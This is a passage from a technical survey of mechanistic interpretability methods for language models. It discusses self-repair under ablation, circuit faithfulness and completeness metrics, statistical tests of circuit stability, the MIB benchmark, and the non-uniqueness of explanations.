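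Holding all available witnesses fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3 1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but lowered the other two scores. Starting with large sets helped more consistently than holding witnesses fixed, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from testing heads in groups.

### Is self-repair really a repair?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the apparent "backup" or "repair" after an ablation comes from components that respond to the ablated one all the time, not from components that start doing something new when it fails. If a later component normally pushes against an earlier one, weakening the earlier one also weakens the push against it.

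They tested this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons that carry a little over half of the total effect. They then varied the signal in these neurons along a scale λ, from +1 (the clean value) through 0 (halfway between the values for the true and false statements) to −1 (the counterfactual value). At each point they measured how much a later unit r supports the correct answer, and they found that this contribution approximately follows a straight line:

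$$\text{contribution}_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Sixty-eight of 81 later units had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so the unit supported the answer more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. A component that switched on only after the core signal fell below some threshold would not follow such a line.

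In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. Much of the apparent repair in this circuit may therefore come from one head that opposes the name movers less when they are weaker.

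But a straight line does not show that a unit opposes the answer in the intact network. Consider two units with the same slope:

| Core signal λ | Contribution if own = 0, γ = −2 | Contribution if own = 2, γ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | −2 | 0 |
| 0 (halfway) | 0 | 2 |
| −1 (counterfactual) | 2 | 4 |

The first unit opposes the answer in the clean run, as the paper's account requires. The second contributes nothing in the clean run but helps when the signal weakens, as a dormant backup would. Ahmad and colleagues show units of the first kind in all four models. But their seven GPT-2 heads include head 10.0, a name mover that supports the correct answer in the intact model. For this head, a negative slope means that it helps more when the other name movers are weakened, which other researchers call compensation.

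The paper therefore gives good evidence that many responses are gradual and already present before any ablation. However, ablating the core still understates how much the core contributes. The evidence is also limited to one task in four models and one circuit in GPT-2 small. The units in the four models were chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity.

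The scale λ is useful whether or not this account of self-repair is right, because it shows that a standard ablation can have different effects on different prompts. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 on the true statement goes past the counterfactual value of 1, to λ = −2. Setting it to 0 on the false statement moves it further from the value for "true", which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Setting it to the average, 2, gives λ = 0 in both cases, but mean ablation is also unreliable when the neuron's values vary between pairs. For head 9.6, Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation gave a λ outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompts.

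### What to do in practice

Running both directions takes little extra compute. For the heads of GPT-2 small, it requires 288 patched runs per pair of prompts instead of 144, and the same runs give the interaction term. A study should report both effects and the gap between them, because readers who see only the noising effect cannot tell an unimportant head from one like 9.6. Researchers should measure the gap with exact patching, because errors in gradient estimates could be as large as the gap.

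The sign of the gap suggests what to test next. If denoising gives the larger effect, other components may supply the same information or respond to the loss, and ablating the strongest components together and rescoring the rest can check for this. If noising gives the larger effect, the component probably needs others to be in their clean state, and patching it along with suspected partners can identify which ones. These are only starting points, because in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same sign in heads with very different roles. When the two prompts are nearly identical, a small gap is also weak evidence of independence, and the test is worth repeating with a counterfactual that differs more.

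Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 runs per pair of prompts. This is feasible for a small study, but there are too many neurons to test every pair of them. Grouping components by their apparent role and ablating each group as a whole, as Wang and colleagues did, takes fewer runs. Neither approach is certain to find a backup that becomes active only when three or more components are ablated together.

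## Checking that the components found carry the concept

A large indirect effect shows that changing a component changes the output on the prompts tested. Researchers need more evidence to claim that the component carries a concept such as grammatical number. Faithfulness, generality and selectivity are three of the criteria for a good mediator. A reader can check a published claim for these and for three further things:

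- Completeness: do the proposed components include the backups and other parts that the full network can fall back on?
- Minimality: does every proposed component contribute?
- Chance: do the components do better than random ones, and would another sample of prompts have led to the same components?

### Three scores for a circuit

Let N be the full network, C a proposed circuit and ∅ the network with every component ablated. For each of these, m is the output measure, such as the average logit difference. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

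$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full network. Wang and colleagues, who studied the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, tested completeness and minimality by ablating further components, K:

$$\text{completeness gap} = |m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)|$$

$$\text{contribution of } v = |m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

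Here C \ K is the circuit without the components in K. A complete circuit has a small gap for every subset K of its components. In a minimal circuit, every component v makes a large contribution for at least one K.

Suppose a network's output is Y = 2 · max(P, Q) + R, and a fourth component, S, affects nothing. Each component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when ablated, so the full network outputs 3.

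| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Largest completeness gap | Does every component contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, R | 1 | 2 | yes |
| P, Q | 2/3 | 1 | yes |
| P, Q, R | 1 | 0 | yes |
| P, Q, R, S | 1 | 0 | no, S does nothing |

The circuit of P and R is perfectly faithful but lacks the backup, Q. If we ablate P, this circuit outputs 1 while the full network still outputs 3. In the circuit of P, Q and R, ablating P alone doesn't change the output, but ablating it after Q lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the minimality test has to try different choices of K.

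Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish. Even a small circuit has too many possible sets K to test them all, so researchers can only try random sets, groups of heads with the same role, and sets chosen to make the gap large.

### How the ablation affects faithfulness

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they ablated at every token position or used activations from single prompts instead of averages. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections and token positions, and the test that best matches this description gave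 a median score well above 100%.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%.

This sensitivity arises partly because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a short program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, but patching from another input preserves it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had marked three search methods as partly wrong on this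 network because their answer key was based on zero ablation, while the searches had used patching. With a matching answer key, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The choice of ablation therefore helps define what the circuit has to do, and a faithfulness score means little unless the paper states which ablation it used.

Miller and colleagues also found scores of tens of thousands of per cent on single prompts, and worried that the circuit matched the model only on average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider such extremes mostly harmless. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit an average, and the scores still varied widely. The worst scores came from prompts where the total effect, which is the denominator of the score, was close to zero. The plain difference between circuit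 and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Papers should therefore report this difference as well as the ratio. A small denominator doesn't explain why the average score changes with the ablation, which remains a problem.

### New prompts

Researchers often test a circuit on new prompts built from the same sentence templates. This can show that the circuit does not depend on particular names or nouns, but it may still depend on the template. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. They also found template-dependent circuits on two other tasks and in Pythia-160M. In one case, patching a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another made the model favour singular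 verbs instead.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in endless ways. Their evidence covers only three simple tasks and two small models, and circuits that share few connections may still share many heads. Still, their results show that an average over templates can hide failures. A stronger test is to leave whole templates out of the search and report a separate score for each.

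Overlap between circuits also needs a baseline. Wu and colleagues tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that such models would use one circuit for all templates. In the sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The increase is therefore not good evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Leaving other concepts alone

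The benchmark questions about a city's country, continent and language come from RAVEL, a dataset that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024. If a researcher patches the continent from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

In the version that Mueller and colleagues use, half the questions are about the patched attribute and half are about another one. The model answers the second half correctly if the patch changes nothing, and the first half correctly if the patch copies everything, so both patches score about 50%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

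| Mediator | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 47% (57%) |
| Set of autoencoder features | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 55% (57%) |
| Set of neurons | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 58% (64%) |
| Learned subspace | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 63% (70%) |
| Learned subspace, trained with a non-linear step | 84% (89%) | 70% (79%) | 72% (79%) |

The last row is a later result from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The paper calls for more controls before anyone concludes that such methods find variables the model itself uses, because flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm.

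A score of 58% for country is only slightly above what a useless patch would get. But the test assumes the model stores the three attributes separately. If the model works out the continent from the country, changing the country should change the continent too, and RAVEL would count this as an error. Patching at a later layer, after the model has determined the continent, could show whether the low score comes from this dependence or from a poorly chosen mediator. Papers should also report the two halves of the test separately, because a single average cannot show whether a patch changes too little or too much.

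### Random components and random signs

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined several statistical checks in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. The models had to name a concept from a description, such as "raisin" for "dried grape", after seeing some examples. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers identified a subspace of 1,180 dimensions, out of 8,192, that the middle and late layers share. They then replaced the descriptions in the examples with mismatched ones and restored only the part of the activation in this subspace. With 24 examples, this recovered up to 91% of the lost log probability, far more than random subspaces of the same size did. The examples came from a fifth of the concepts and the test questions from the rest. They found similar results on four other tasks, including antonyms and capital cities.

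A random baseline is harder to beat when the subspace is large. In Qwen2.5 3B, the chosen subspace had 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, and random subspaces often did as well or better. A random subspace this large keeps, on average, three quarters of the squared length of any change, so no subspace of this size could easily stand out. Xu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that small models rely less on a shared subspace. In large models, random directions are too easy to beat because they contain little of the activations' natural variation. Directions drawn from that variation are a stricter control, as in the authority experiment.

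The simplest way to express uncertainty about a single component's average effect is a bootstrap confidence interval. The researcher samples the original prompts with replacement, recalculates the average effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages gives the interval. If the prompts come from a few templates, the researcher should resample whole templates, because prompts from the same template are not independent evidence.

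A sign-flip test asks whether an average effect could have arisen by chance. If a component had no real effect, positive and negative values would be equally likely, so flipping their signs at random should often give an average as large as the real one. Consider two heads, each tested on five prompts:

| Head | Effects on the five prompts | Average | Sign patterns with an average at least as large |
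|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 of 32 |
| Dominated by one prompt | 1.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.3 | 10 of 32 |

The averages are equal, but only the consistent head gives good evidence of an effect.

Testing many heads also produces false positives. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so a 5% threshold for each would let through about 256 even if none had any effect. Xu and colleagues flipped signs at random 5,000 times and recorded the largest effect among all the heads each time. They counted a head as significant only if its real effect exceeded 95% of these maxima, which limits the chance of even one false positive to about 5%. The test looked only for heads that help the model, so it would miss heads that push the model away from the right answer. With enough prompts, even a tiny effect can be significant, so effect size still matters.

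### Whether another sample gives the same circuit

The search can return different circuits for different samples of the prompts, even when each component's effect is estimated precisely. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.56, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared connections.

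Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.80, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to rewording than to resampling. However, the averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't contradict the template effects that Wu and colleagues found.

Méloux and colleagues attribute much of the instability to variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its average, and for effects estimated by attribution patching it often exceeded the average. But averaging over 1,000 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 3% of the average, even when the standard deviation equals the average. Connections close to the cut-off for inclusion are a more likely source of instability, since a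 small change in their scores can move them in or out of the circuit.

The choice of settings can matter even more. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one version of the search kept 10 connections for the task of completing a range of years, and another kept 28. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, yet the two shared only three connections. The evidence is weaker for the John and Mary task, where the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this inaccurate would not support a claim about the mechanism even if every search found the same circuit.

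Better scoring can make circuits more consistent across samples. Integrated gradients give every step between the prompts equal weight, even if a component's activation changes mostly in one step. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. When they split a large dataset into separate samples, the circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with integrated gradients, and often more.

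In 2024, Shi and colleagues introduced formal hypothesis tests of whether a circuit is faithful. Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests take the circuit as given. A circuit can therefore pass even if a new sample of prompts would have produced a different one, so a paper should report tests of both the circuit's faithfulness and its stability across samples of prompts.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

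The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has two tracks. One tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that find where a model stores a named variable. The tasks are the John and Mary task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, and RAVEL, which appears only in the variable track. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A private test set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

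The circuit track measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combines the results into two scores:

$$\text{performance ratio} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{distance from the model} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here k is the proportion of the model's connections that are in the circuit. The performance ratio is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The distance measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best.

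| Search method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen 2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
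| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The numbers are distances from the model. Integrated gradients did best overall. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, perhaps because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, or because it scores each connection separately. Circuits made of whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts each component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes the circuits large.

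Small differences in distance are a poor guide to which method finds the smallest circuit. If one method reached perfect faithfulness with 0.1% of the connections and another needed 2%, their distances would differ by only about 0.02. In GPT-2 small, those circuits would have about 32 and 640 connections.

In the variable track, autoencoder features were no better than neurons. Learned subspaces did best overall, though sometimes by a small margin. On the easy science questions, they carried the position of the answer in Llama 3.1 8B 74% of the time, compared with 69% for sets of neurons.

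Three teams entered the circuit track of the 2025 shared task. One averaged the scores from several search methods, which raised the performance ratio on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. At both values, the circuits preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, so the increase doesn't make them more faithful. Another team resampled the prompts and removed connections whose effects changed sign between samples. This matched or slightly improved the best distances on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B the distance was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from the best earlier method. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, no method was best on both measures.

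### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Some researchers doubt that these tests can ever single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes an experiment on a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that on their own gave the right answer to every input. They labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates that fitted their activations, which produced 45,543 interpretations. In a separate test, they used interventions to look for two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

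More than one label can fit the same neuron. Suppose its activation is x + y, the sum of the two inputs. If we count any value above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, and if we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. Both labels fit every activation the network produces.

Interventions can rule out such labels. If this neuron alone determines the output, changing its activation from 1 to 2 changes the answer from 1 to 0. The neuron stores a count with three values, but the OR label treats 1 and 2 as the same value, so it wrongly predicts no change. The AND label fails the same way when the activation changes from 0 to 1. The 45,543 interpretations only had to fit existing activations, so they are weaker evidence of ambiguity than the 159 alignments, which passed intervention tests. But the researchers tested only two of 56 possible algorithms this way, so a full search might have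 found many more alignments.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might constrain them further, but nobody has shown that this leaves only one explanation.

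It is reasonable to accept an explanation that is not unique when the goal is to correct an error, provided that it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Stricter tests are better for finding out which algorithm the model uses. In the network Y = 2 · max(P, Q) + R, the circuits {P, R} and {Q, R} are both perfectly faithful but fail the completeness test, while the circuit with all three components passes. The two smaller circuits looked like competing explanations because P and Q back each other up. When two explanations pass every existing test, researchers should look for an intervention on which their predictions differ. If none exists, the choice between them does not affect any prediction about the behaviour under study.

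### The researcher's choice of name

Another objection is that causal analysis depends on variables that the researcher has to define. A patch can show that a direction affects whether a model calls a statement true, but the direction could represent truth, common belief or a confident tone. The researcher chooses the name, and a different choice would have led to an experiment with different prompts. Epidemiologists have the same problem. Miguel Hernán argued in 2016 that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, since surgery, exercise and illness could have different effects. Methods that find features without labels have this problem too, because someone still has to choose the data and the algorithm and decide what each feature means.

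This objection is right that no indirect effect can establish which name for a component is correct, but researchers can compare names by testing what each one predicts on new prompts. To distinguish truth from common belief, they could use true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept. They could also state the same fact confidently and hesitantly to distinguish truth from tone. The choice of name mattered for the Othello network, where "mine" and "theirs" described the linear directions well but "black" and "white" did not.

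Researchers can also test whether they have named a mediator correctly. They can publish a definition of the concept and ask several people to label a sample of prompts and outputs without knowing which ones the researchers patched. A language model could then apply the same definition to a larger sample, with people checking some of its labels. If the people often disagree, the definition is too vague to test. If they agree but the patch changes outputs they consider unrelated to the concept, the mediator needs a different name or is not selective.
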